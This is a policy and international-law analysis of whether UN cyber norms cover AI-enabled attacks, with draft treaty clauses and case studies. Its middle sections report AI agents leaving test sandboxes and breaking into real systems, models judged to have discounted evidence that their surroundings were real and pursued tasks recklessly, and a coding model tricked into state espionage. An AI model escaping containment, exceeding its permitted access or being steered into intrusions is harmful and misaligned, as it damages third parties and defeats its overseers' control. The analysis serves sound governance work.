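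Outsiders would almost never be able to observe a breach. A victim might infer automation from its logs, for instance if an intruder tried thousands of options without a break, but could not tell from them whether an official in another country had signed an order. Even an inspector who saw the order might not be able to tell whether the official had properly reviewed it. The Future Society records that participants who considered military AI in the London discussion warned that it is difficult to verify whether a human is merely "rubber-stamping" what the machine proposes.

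Some defences also have to act without waiting for a person. Futurescot describes an NCSC plan in which "red" agents search for weaknesses and "blue" agents detect and contain break-ins at machine speed. A limit that covered only systems belonging to someone else would not restrict these agents while they stayed on the defender's own network. An agent that followed an attacker onto a server abroad would need authorisation, and waiting for it might let the attacker escape.

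#### Release

A limit on release would bind developers who publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), people who distribute attack frameworks, and companies that sell access to either. Of the possible limits, this one comes closest to addressing the problem the NCSC describes. Its analysts judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would spread the ability to break into systems to more states and private groups by 2027.

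A breach of this limit would often be easy to observe, because anyone can check whether weights have been published. Theft, leaks and private sales are harder to detect. The larger difficulty is that publication cannot be undone. Open models that attackers have already downloaded will keep working whatever governments agree, so a limit adopted now could restrict only later, more capable models.

A limit would seriously harm defenders if "attack-capable" included every tool that can break into something. Red teams would lose their own frameworks, and small organisations and university researchers would lose open models, which they rely on because these are cheap and can run on their own machines. "Uncontrolled" also needs a definition. A developer can check customers and cut off those who misuse a hosted service, but it has no control over a model once the weights are public. A strict limit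 on uncontrolled release would therefore, in practice, ban open-weight models above some level of ability.

#### Capability

Someone would have to set that level and test for it. One possible definition is the "Critical" rating in OpenAI's internal safety rules. A model gets this rating if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. According to Constantin, the AI Security Institute believes its Zero Energy results support this rating for both Astra models.

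It is therefore too late to forbid building such a model. Governments could still forbid deploying one without safeguards, but they would have to decide how good the safeguards must be. In OpenAI's own tests, which tried to trick its models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can try many times.

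Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy but solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, so a government could place it above or below the line by choosing between them. Tests also go out of date quickly. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". A treaty or norm that named a particular test might soon be obsolete. Governments would do better to describe the ability in words and let technical bodies update the tests.

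Outsiders can test a public model, but they need the developer's cooperation to test one kept for internal use or a version with the safeguards off. An intelligence service that develops its own model seems unlikely to cooperate.

Legitimate research needs the same ability. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) describes how a Microsoft laboratory is extending its search for flaws from Windows to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The kernel's maintainers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A ban on training such models would prevent these repairs as well as attacks. Safeguards do less damage, but they can also block defenders, because a request to exploit a flaw looks much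 the same whoever sends it.

#### Control

The remaining option is to require that whoever starts an operation can stop it. A state would breach this limit by launching an agent that copies itself from machine to machine and can't be recalled, even if the agent did no harm. The limit would also cover companies and researchers if governments wrote it into national law. This would matter in practice, because models from four leading developers reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, as Martin noted in September.

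Whether outsiders notice a breach of a control limit depends on what goes wrong. An agent that spreads to thousands of unrelated networks leaves evidence around the world. If the agent stays where its operator sent it, nobody else can tell whether it had a working off-switch. Evidence of a breach would therefore often appear only after the harm, though it might then be strong.

Defenders would lose little from a ban on software that its operators cannot stop, since few of them need it. Researchers could still study self-spreading code in sealed laboratories. States might also accept this ban more readily than the other limits, because a runaway agent endangers the government that launched it, and the ban would not take away any target or weapon that the government can reliably use. The ban's weakness is that it would allow a fully controlled attack on a power grid.

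### Interface's red flags

Anyone drafting such a limit can borrow from work on state hacking in general. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from a European technology think tank, sets out seven "red flags" that mark a state-backed operation outside armed conflict as irresponsible. The study drew on 34 interviews with practitioners and researchers, a survey and a two-day workshop. The flags are:

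- causing physical harm, injury or death;
- inflicting widespread psychological harm;
- intervening in domestic political processes;
- triggering physical disruption or destruction;
- pre-positioning for civilian disruption;
- preparing the military battleground;
- lacking or losing operational control.

Interface intends the flags as warnings. When a victim sees one, it should respond firmly, and the operator should expect that response. The flags have no legal force and could acquire political force only if victims responded consistently.

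The flags are more concrete than the UN norms, which makes them useful for drafting. Interface observes that German law designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure, so on a literal reading norm 13(f) would permit an attack on a smaller hospital even if patients died. A drafter can avoid this by naming hospitals explicitly. The flag for injury and death also avoids the argument over the word "intentionally" in 13(f), because it depends on what an operation causes, not on what its operators intended.

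The flag for pre-positioning covers the hidden access that 13(f) leaves out. Interface concedes that a victim often cannot tell whether an intruder plans to spy or to disrupt, and suggests examining the intruder's tools. Malware that is tailored to industrial equipment, or built so that operators can easily add a data-wiping function, points to disruption. Examining tools may help less with AI agents, because a general-purpose agent could write a wiping program when it needed one and carry nothing suspicious until then.

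Losing operational control matters most for AI. Interface's organisational examples include agencies that act without clear oversight and governments that hand operations to companies, criminals or universities without supervising them. Its technical examples include self-spreading malware without a reliable kill switch, AI-written code that nobody has reviewed, and access points left open for others to exploit. The study's past cases include three self-spreading programs that reached unintended targets around the world.

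An AI agent can combine both kinds of failure, because its operators delegate decisions to it, as they would to a contractor, and it may spread or behave unpredictably, as malware can. A drafter could turn the flag into questions a government should be able to answer before an operation: who approved it, what the agent can reach, whether the agent can copy itself, how a person would stop it, and what it will leave behind.

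Some governments would not welcome the list. Interface recruited its working group mostly from a transatlantic network and paid particular attention to Chinese campaigns. But the list's examples of irresponsible operations include the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges and malware planted in Russia's power grid, so it doesn't only criticize the West's rivals. The flags on psychological harm and political interference would be the hardest to get into a UN text, because they would reopen the old dispute over whether the talks should cover information as well as infrastructure.

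### An illustrative wording

The simplest text would be "States should not use AI to attack critical infrastructure." Governments could probably accept that sentence, because each would decide what counts as critical and none would have to change how it supervises its agents. A more useful version might have five clauses. The following wording only illustrates how they could work together, and no government has proposed it.

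1. Outside armed conflict, a State should not conduct or knowingly support an operation in which an AI system disrupts hospitals, or public supplies of electricity or water, in another State, or gains hidden access that would allow such disruption.
2. A State should not let an AI system break into any other computer system abroad unless a designated official has approved the target and the intended effect.
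3. A State should not begin an operation under clause 2 unless its operators can confine the AI system to the approved target and stop every copy of it at any time.
4. A State should prevent developers under its jurisdiction from releasing an AI system that can break into well-defended networks without human help, unless independent tests have shown that its safeguards block such use and that users cannot remove them.
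5. Clauses 1 to 3 do not apply where the owner of the affected system has agreed to the operation.

**Clause 1** goes further than norm 13(f). It names three services, so nobody has to consult a national list, and it drops the condition that the operation must already violate international law. Its opening words leave wartime attacks to humanitarian law, which makes the clause easier to accept. Because the clause depends on what the AI system does, it also covers an agent that is sent into a ministry's network and shuts down a hospital by mistake. States would most resist the part about hidden access, because spying and sabotage can require the same access and they would have to give up some AI-run espionage. They could narrow the clause to access intended for disruption, but then a victim would have to prove intent.

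**Clause 2** covers everything else, including ordinary espionage, which it permits once an official has approved it. Outsiders could not check whether an official had done so. Still, the clause would make it less useful for a government to blame an AI system for choosing the wrong target, because the government would be admitting that no official had approved that target.

**Clause 3** reinforces that approval, because an official's choice of target means little if the agent can spread to other networks. The words "every copy" matter because an agent that has installed itself on a victim's computers may keep running after its operator's server goes offline. Where operators might lose contact with the agent, for example inside an isolated network, they would have to build in a time limit after which it shuts itself down. If an agent spreads, victims in other countries can collect and compare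 copies, so a serious breach of this clause might be discovered without any inspection.

**Clause 4** extends the text to companies, and through them to some of the criminals they unknowingly supply. It would let a developer sell access to a highly capable model behind tested safeguards, but would in effect rule out publishing the weights, since people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing forbidden requests. Regulators would have to decide whether refusing 91.5% of those requests counts as blocking them. The clause would do little about the cheap open models already in use, and because it covers only release, it would not apply to a model that a state builds and keeps for its own forces.

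**Clause 5** protects testers a power company hires to attack its own network, whether or not they use AI. It does not protect a police force that sends an AI agent to disable a criminal's server abroad, because the criminal has not agreed to the attack. The police could still do this under clauses 2 and 3 if an official approved it and they had a way to stop the agent.

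## Whether the existing norms cover attacks carried out by AI

The eleven norms refer to ICT activity in general, not to particular tools, so they apply in the same way whether a state's operators type every command or hand the job to an AI agent. A state that shuts down a foreign power grid has damaged critical infrastructure in either case. People who see no need for a special rule on AI usually start from this technology-neutrality argument.

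Staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI argue in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that the UN norms apply to AI agents because agents acting online are part of the ICT environment. The International Court of Justice similarly advised in 1996 that humanitarian law applies to "all kinds of weapons", including future ones. Boutin cites that opinion in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* and argues that lawyers should work out how existing rules apply to AI before anyone drafts new ones.

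Governments gradually came to describe AI as neutral. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) traces how the second OEWG discussed AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At first, delegations mainly said AI would make known threats worse, while China, Russia and a group of like-minded states objected that the subject belonged to other UN bodies. By the group's last year, Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and South Korea were among those describing AI as a neutral technology with both good and bad uses. The final report adopted by the OEWG (UN OEWG, 2025) describes technologies as "neutral in and of themselves" and says AI models have "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity.

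That passage is in the chapter on threats, and states did not add that the eleven norms apply to AI agents. A government that accepts the passage would probably find it hard to argue that an attack falls outside the norms because an agent carried it out. But several norms apply only if a state acted, or if somebody knew or intended something, and an AI agent can do harm that no official ordered, expected or noticed.

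### The people behind the machine

The law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in its 2001 articles, determines when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. The acts of a state's soldiers, spies and officials count as its own, even when those people exceed their authority. A private group's acts also count as the state's if the group follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control.

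Boutin explains that a state can be responsible for a breach of international law that its officials committed unintentionally, unless the rule requires intent, as the ban on genocide does. The victim also does not need to show damage. Norm 13(f), on critical infrastructure, is narrower because it contains the word "intentionally". A state could therefore owe reparation for an accident that does not violate the voluntary norm.

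The articles presuppose a human act or omission. If an AI agent acts on its own and its operator has no real control over the result, a state might claim that there was no human conduct to attribute. Boutin argues that for a system that runs by itself once activated, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it and the limits set on it. If an operator formally approves each step but cannot assess it in time, the relevant conduct may be that of the officials who adopted the system. Boutin concludes that states face no "responsibility gap" for military AI. One could also treat a very advanced system as itself an agent of the state, but Boutin finds this troubling because it would imply that the machine is a legal or moral subject.

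These rules and the norms lead to different results in the six cases below.

| Case | Closest norm | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| State espionage through a commercial AI model | 13(f), critical infrastructure | No damage or impairment |
| A state's agent disables a hospital by mistake | 13(f), critical infrastructure | Intent |
| Criminals attack with a downloaded model | 13(c), use of territory | State conduct and knowledge |
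| A company's agent leaves a test and enters real systems | 13(c), use of territory | State conduct and knowledge |
| A state permits the release of an attack-capable model | 13(i), malicious tools | Whether the model is a malicious tool |
| Laboratories hold back weaknesses in cryptography | 13(j), vulnerability reporting | No expectation that governments disclose |

### Espionage through a commercial model

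On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it described as Chinese and state-sponsored had misused its coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage against targets including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People selected the targets and tricked the model into cooperating. The model then carried out most of the intrusions with little supervision and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value, according to Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), a report on a workshop held the same week.

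Intent is clear in this case, since people chose the victims and wanted their data. But norm 13(f) does not apply, because stealing data neither damages nor impairs a system. The intruders also left hidden ways back in, but the norm does not cover preparation, even if they meant to use these for sabotage later. Norm 13(f) would not apply to human hackers who stole the same files either. This is how defenders of technology neutrality say the norms work, and it means the gap for espionage extends to AI.

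"State-sponsored" is not a legal category, so whether the law of state responsibility attributes the operation to China depends on how the operators were connected to the state. If they were officials, their conduct was China's. If they were contractors, a victim would need evidence that China instructed, directed or controlled them, and evidence of payment or encouragement would not be enough. Norm 13(f) requires less evidence on this point because it also covers a state that knowingly supports an operation. Even after proving China's role, a victim would still have to show a breach, for instance by arguing that any unauthorised entry into a government's computers violates its sovereignty, which many governments do not accept.

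One change AI brought is that an attacker who uses a hosted model works through the developer's service, where the developer may notice the attack, as Anthropic did. The developer can then alert its own government. Under norm 13(c), on the use of a state's territory, that government should take feasible steps if the operation is internationally wrongful and passes through its networks. Hosted models could therefore give governments knowledge they would otherwise lack, though this helps little with espionage that breaks no rule.

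Workshop participants disagreed about whether AI changes cyber operations in degree or in kind. Some argued that the possible effects remain the same, so existing law is generally sufficient. Others replied that the number and scale of operations may soon exceed what states can defend against, and that lawyers should revisit their conclusions as the technology develops. The workshop report adopts the first view, which is probably right about the law, but the second group has identified a policy problem. Governments could more easily tolerate a gap in the norms for espionage when spying required scarce, skilled people, and the norms don't address the quantity of operations.

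### A hospital that nobody chose

Suppose an intelligence service sends an AI agent into a foreign defence ministry's network with orders to disable a logistics database. The agent finds that an outside company runs the database, and it shuts down that company's servers. A hospital that uses the same servers loses access to its patient records for a week. The officials who sent the agent did not know the hospital existed.

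The state conducted the operation, which impaired a service to the public. It is much less clear that anyone impaired it *intentionally*. The officials wanted only to disable a database. The agent's logs may show that it planned the shutdown as a step towards its goal, but the norm concerns a state's intentions, and treating the agent's plan as the state's own would require the legal construction that Boutin finds troubling. The victim could argue that intending to disrupt *some* foreign system is enough, but a government that had picked a military target would be unlikely to accept this.

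The narrow reading also gives officials a reason to keep their instructions vague, because the more they leave to the AI agent, the less of the resulting harm they intend. An official who names one database intends to disable that database, while one who tells the agent to "disrupt logistics" and lets it choose the targets does not intend to disable any particular system.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state cannot disown its officials' decision to send an AI agent by pointing out that the agent did something unexpected. It is harder to establish which obligation the state broke. Unlawful intervention normally involves coercion, and a government can hardly coerce anyone by accident, so a violation of sovereignty is the likelier basis. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) distinguishes two ways of violating sovereignty: infringing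 a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping inherently governmental functions. Loss of a hospital's systems might qualify as either, depending on the damage and on who runs the hospital.

The article also raises the question of whether a violation of sovereignty requires intent. In its example, a state uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. If the rule requires intent, the victim may have no claim under it. There would then be a second reason that norm 13(f) does not apply, because the norm covers only operations that already break international law.

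Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, proposes judging cyberattacks carried out by AI on effects, causation and foreseeability. Since nobody may be able to reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did, Marques argues that the legal test should be what the state could reasonably have expected when it deployed the system. The International Court of Justice also looked at effects in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), where it assessed whether an operation was an armed attack by its "scale and effects". Australia, Estonia, France and the United States are among the states that judge cyber force mainly by its consequences.

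A state that deployed an agent without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision would be responsible for harm that followed from predictable behaviour. Marques compares this with the Stuxnet malware, which was reportedly aimed at particular industrial equipment but spread well beyond it. An enemy's tampering would rarely excuse the state, because the main methods of manipulating AI systems are already well known. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented tampering might break the chain of causation.

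This is a good answer for legal rules that do not mention intent, although the Court's test measures how serious an attack is, not whether an accident can be a breach. The answer does not resolve the problem for norm 13(f), which includes the word "intentionally." Foreseeability is also hard to apply, because officials can foresee that an agent may do something unexpected without foreseeing that it will disable a particular hospital. Partnership on AI staff, who think existing law provides a foundation, concede that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm and that agents may act unpredictably. The workshop report adds that current testing often cannot give commanders much certainty.

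Still, governments can less credibly claim to be surprised by what their AI agents do. Since July 2026, developers have publicly reported agents that left their assigned environments and broke into real systems. A government that now sends an agent abroad without effective limits on where it can go knows this can happen, even if it cannot predict the victim.

### Criminals with a downloaded model

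A gang with no state backing could download an open-weight model in one country, run it on rented servers in a second and use it to disable a water company in a third. Norm 13(f) would not cover the gang, because it applies only to attacks that states conduct or support. Norm 13(c) would apply to the first two countries only if their governments knew about the attack and the attack was an internationally wrongful act. On a strict reading, a private gang cannot commit such an act.

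The knowledge element is harder to satisfy when the gang uses a downloaded model, because no developer sees its requests and can raise the alarm as Anthropic did. Automation also leaves less time for a warning. If an attack takes hours and a diplomatic notification takes days, the notified government can still investigate and preserve evidence, but it is too late to stop the attack.

*The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) proposes that due diligence should include a duty to monitor for cyber harm to other states. A government could then no longer excuse itself by claiming not to know about harm that reasonable monitoring would have revealed. But under the UN's 2021 guidance, states are not expected to monitor all activity on their territory. A limited duty might satisfy both the proposal and the guidance, for example if governments required companies that rent out servers to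 look for signs of automated attacks. Applying the duty to models that people run at home would mean inspecting private computers, which would be hard to reconcile with the norm on privacy.

Okwori's account of the underlying legal obligation also helps with the problem of private gangs. The obligation concerns acts "contrary to the rights of other states", a broader category than internationally wrongful acts. It goes back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which held Canada responsible for fumes that a privately owned smelter sent into the United States. By analogy, a state might be responsible for failing to stop a gang it never directed.

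The law of state responsibility would treat that failure as the state's own conduct. Whether the failure breaches an obligation depends on the unresolved dispute over due diligence in cyberspace. The UN OEWG recorded only that states would "welcome further discussions" on norm 13(c). Some states may not want to hold these discussions in a security forum. Persi Paoli and colleagues found strong disagreement over whether the blurred line between state and private groups' capabilities is a matter of international peace and security or of crime.

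Norm 13(h), on requests for assistance, fits this case best. The water company's government can ask the other two governments to curb malicious activity against its critical infrastructure without proving that any state was behind it. It can do so even though the gang is private and used AI, but the request will work only if the other governments are willing and able to respond.

### Company agents that leave their tests

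On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement but could not identify the model responsible.

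Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Claire Cameron, 2026) reports that the agent had left the closed environment of a security test and reached the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in a statement, quoted in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), that it had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks for the test.

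Other cases soon became public. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. On 23 September the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Anthropic had reported four incidents by 9 September. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) describes an incident at Meta, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describes one at Google.

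Alston & Bird (2026) observe that in earlier AI-assisted intrusions, people had told an AI system to break in and had stayed involved to some degree. At Hugging Face, apparently no one had done either. The breach therefore does not meet norm 13(f)'s requirements of state conduct and intent. It is also a poor test of norms between states, because both companies have their headquarters in the United States. The German and Australian cases are better tests. A government owned the Australian database, so if another state's agency had sent the AI agent, Australia could at least have argued that the intrusion violated its sovereignty.

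The word "intentionally" in norm 13(f) fits Anthropic's incidents poorly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The testers wanted an attack on a target they believed was artificial. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Some legal systems treat recklessness in people as fault, but norm 13(f) does not mention it.

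Norm 13(c) could apply to the United States as the developers' home country, but only if its government knew about the attack. Even the victim, Hugging Face, mistook the incident for a criminal attack until OpenAI came forward, according to the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron in *The five-day gap*. The government now knows that tests can go wrong, but the 2021 guidance on norm 13(c) refers to awareness of a wrongful act, which is more specific than awareness of a risk.

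Staff at the Partnership on AI read due diligence more broadly, to mean that states should try to prevent or reduce the harm that agents cause abroad, whether through malfunction or misuse. On this reading, a government could be at fault for letting companies test dangerous agents without proper containment. Coco and Dias, who apply due diligence to AI, note that AI decisions are often unpredictable or inexplicable. So a government can hardly predict each break-in, but it can require isolated test networks, working off-switches and prompt reporting.

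The law of state responsibility adds little when a private company runs the test on its own initiative. If a government laboratory ran the test or directed the company to run it, the victim's loss would be the same, but attributing the intrusion to the state would be straightforward. The remaining question, as with the hospital, would be whether an unintended intrusion breaches any rule.

Victims of private tests therefore depend on national law, and courts have not yet ruled on this point. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, wanted some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but was not planning to sue. In December, Rossini still saw essential gaps in liability, especially for developers of AI models (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026).

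Norm 13(b), on weighing the evidence after an incident, suits this case well. If the victim had been a defence ministry during a crisis, it might have spent those five days blaming a rival. Governments now have to consider the possibility that nobody meant to attack, which the 2015 experts probably did not have in mind. They can confirm or rule out this explanation much faster if developers check their own systems and quickly admit what they find.

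### Permission to release a model

In this case, a government knows from tests that a model can break into well-defended networks but still lets the developer publish the weights. Months later, criminals and a foreign intelligence service use the model against hospitals in several countries.

The government did not conduct the attacks. It expected some misuse but did not know who would attack whom, so it probably did not "knowingly support" them within the meaning of norm 13(f). Norm 13(c) does not clearly apply either, because the attacks may have come from other countries and publishing software is not in itself an internationally wrongful act.

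The closest match is norm 13(i), on malicious tools. However, the principle of technology neutrality, which brings an AI attack under norm 13(f), makes it easier to argue that an AI model falls outside norm 13(i). If technologies are "neutral in and of themselves", it is difficult to call a general-purpose model malicious, especially when defenders use it to find and repair flaws.

Defenders of the existing norms can answer that a tool should be judged by how people are likely to use it. In the final report of the UN OEWG, states proposed steps to ensure that the development, dissemination and export of commercial intrusion capabilities are consistent with international law. A model that anyone can direct to break into networks has a similar effect to those capabilities, even if its developer gives it away. But the report also states that such measures should not harm developing countries'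 ability to use ICT tools lawfully. Governments that rely on cheap open models would probably cite that passage against any restriction on publishing weights.

A government that wants to act does not need a new norm. It could already adopt the measures Just Security recommends, such as rigorous testing before and after deployment and limits on what an agent can do, as its "reasonable steps" under norm 13(i). But a government that adopted none of these measures could still claim to comply, because the norm only requires it to "seek to prevent" the spread of tools that nobody has defined.

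Attribution is easy under the law of state responsibility, because granting permission is the state's own act. It is harder to find an obligation that the permission broke. A state that helps another state commit a wrong can share responsibility if it knows the circumstances, but publishing a model for the whole world is very different from helping one attacker with one operation. Due diligence is a better candidate, since misuse of a powerful open model is surely foreseeable in Marques's sense. However, Marques is writing about states that deploy the technology themselves, and here independent attackers come between the permission and the harm.

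Boutin argues that a state can be responsible before any harm occurs if it develops or buys military AI without ensuring that the system can comply with international law. This argument covers a state's own forces much better than the private products it allows. Boutin also discusses strict liability, under which an actor is liable for damage from a hazardous but lawful activity even if it took care. Extending strict liability to the release of dangerous models would close much of the gap. Boutin generally prefers to apply existing law, but accepts that strict liability would require new rules even for military AI.

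### Weaknesses in cryptography that laboratories hold back

Banks, governments and messaging services rely on cryptography to keep information secret and confirm who sent it. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding details of findings about weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

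Neither 13(f) nor 13(c) applies, because nobody has reported an attack based on these findings, even though the laboratories know what they found and are deliberately withholding it. The relevant norm is 13(j), on reporting vulnerabilities and sharing remedies.

The laboratories' conduct looks fairly good under this norm, since telling the authorities first and publishing later resembles coordinated disclosure. Usually, though, a single manufacturer can prepare a fix, whereas a widely used cryptographic method is built into countless products and takes years to replace. Governments had begun to discuss a replacement before these findings, when the UN OEWG drew attention to the need to prepare for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), US officials have urged a faster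 switch, which could count as sharing a remedy without revealing the weakness.

The harder problem is that the United States learned the details before other governments. Its intelligence agencies could exploit the weakness against foreign systems that still depend on the old method. Governments are not expected to disclose what they know under norm 13(j), and using the weakness for espionage would again fall outside norm 13(f). Nothing suggests that the United States has done this, but if it did, other governments would struggle to find a norm to cite.

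The *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause. If a company withheld findings on a government's instructions, the withholding might count as the state's conduct. But no generally accepted rule obliges states to tell one another about cryptographic weaknesses, so the state would not have breached an obligation and would bear no responsibility.

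A broader reading of norm 13(j) could still help. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. States could agree that sharing remedies under 13(j) includes warning all governments early that a method needs replacing, while keeping the technical details secret. That would fit the norm's wording and let each government judge how urgently to act.

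### How far reinterpretation can go

Those who think reinterpretation is enough also argue on practical grounds that governments can publish a shared reading without reopening the list of norms. Governments could state, for instance, that deciding to deploy an AI agent counts as conducting whatever the agent then does, or that a government is treated as knowing what reasonable monitoring would have revealed. A separate AI norm might do harm if it led a government to claim that the older norms had never applied to AI.

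States have made progress this way before. Gronke and Steinbrecher describe how states first agreed that international law applies to ICTs and then turned to how it applies. In their published positions on sovereignty or due diligence, governments could state whether an unintended act by an AI agent can be a breach. A government can do this alone, and a court or an injured state can later hold it to that position.

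The voluntary norms are harder to broaden through interpretation. Reading "intentionally" to include recklessness would change what the 2015 experts wrote, and a government accused of disabling a hospital by accident would insist on the original word. No court is responsible for deciding which reading is correct. Governments could adopt the broader reading by consensus, but that would require the same agreement as a new norm.

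The difficulty with espionage and the release of models is political. Many governments spy on one another's networks, and many want access to powerful open models. Clearer definitions would not change either interest, and no reasonable interpretation of the norms would treat copying a file as damage to a power station.

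## How states have behaved since agreeing the norms

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the eleven norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Governments have since accused one another of attacking or infiltrating power grids, water systems and a satellite network, the kinds of critical infrastructure that norm 13(f) is meant to protect.

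The table lists the main cases. Its last column applies 13(f) as written and assumes that the accused state was responsible.

| Case | Effect | State accused | Norm 13(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Russia | Probable breach |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv lost power for an hour | Russia | Probable breach |
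| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion in damage worldwide | Russia | Probable breach in Ukraine, arguable elsewhere |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems stopped working | Russia | Depends on the law of war |
| Volt Typhoon, public since May 2023 | Hidden access, no known disruption | China | Outside the norm |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Wrecked controllers and a stopped turbine, no loss of supply | Russia | Probable breach, in part |
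| Caracas blackout, January 2026 | Minutes without power for most residents, three days for some | United States | Cause and legality disputed |
| US water and energy systems, 2026 | Disrupted controls and financial loss | Iran | Probable breach, depending on the law of war |

### Sabotage in Ukraine and its spread

In the 2015 attack, intruders took over control-room computers at three regional electricity companies and opened the circuit breakers. They also corrupted devices that operators needed to close the breakers remotely, so crews had to drive to the substations and close them by hand. On 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer did much of this automatically at a substation near Kyiv. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from overload, which could have caused lasting physical damage.

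Both attacks fit 13(f) about as well as a real case can, because the attackers deliberately cut off the public's electricity. Many governments would regard doing that to another country as a violation of its sovereignty. The law of war arguably applied too, since fighting in eastern Ukraine had begun in 2014. Yet other governments did very little about the attacks for years. The EU sanctioned the responsible unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in July 2020, and the United States charged six of its officers that October.

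Security researchers call this unit Sandworm. On 27 June 2017 it released NotPetya, a self-spreading program hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya looked like ransomware but gave victims no working way to recover their files. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, then spread to companies worldwide, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

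The harm inside Ukraine probably breached norm 13(f). Outside Ukraine, whether there was a breach depends on the word "intentionally" in that norm, because Russia could say it never meant to stop Danish container ships. This is a weak excuse when the program spreads by itself, but the wording allows it. Tampering with a software update also went against norm 13(i), on supply chains, wherever the victims were.

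The Viasat attack came about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It erased the memory of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces relied on. Civilians across Europe lost internet access, and the operators of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote contact with them. Because the network served an army at war, Russia could argue that it was a lawful target and that the attack did not breach 13(f). The counter-argument is that the invasion was illegal and that the attackers ignored foreseeable harm to civilians in other countries.

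Sandworm cut power in Ukraine again later that year. *Layered Ambiguity*, Louise Marie Hurel's paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how Sandworm coordinated these cuts with missile strikes and then used data-wiping malware to add to the damage.

### Access without damage

In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of five English-speaking countries exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group inside American communications, energy, transport and water networks. US agencies said in February 2024 that the group had maintained access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It had taken little of the information spies usually want, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war. China denied this.

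At the UN on 17 February 2025, the American delegate condemned China's "wide-scale pre-positioning" and accused it of threatening services to civilians in order to deter US action, according to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*. Since 13(f) does not cover preparation, the Americans could not cite a norm that China had clearly broken. China replied by asking the United States to promise that it had never done the same anywhere in the world. That request was awkward for the United States, which in Hurel's assessment almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks for intelligence purposes before its raid there in January 2026.

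Pre-positioning can influence a government even if nobody uses the access. Joshi (2026), in *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works*, argues that the possibility of its use changes how leaders should assess and respond to cyber threats. So a state can gain some of the coercive benefit of an attack on infrastructure without doing what the norm prohibits.

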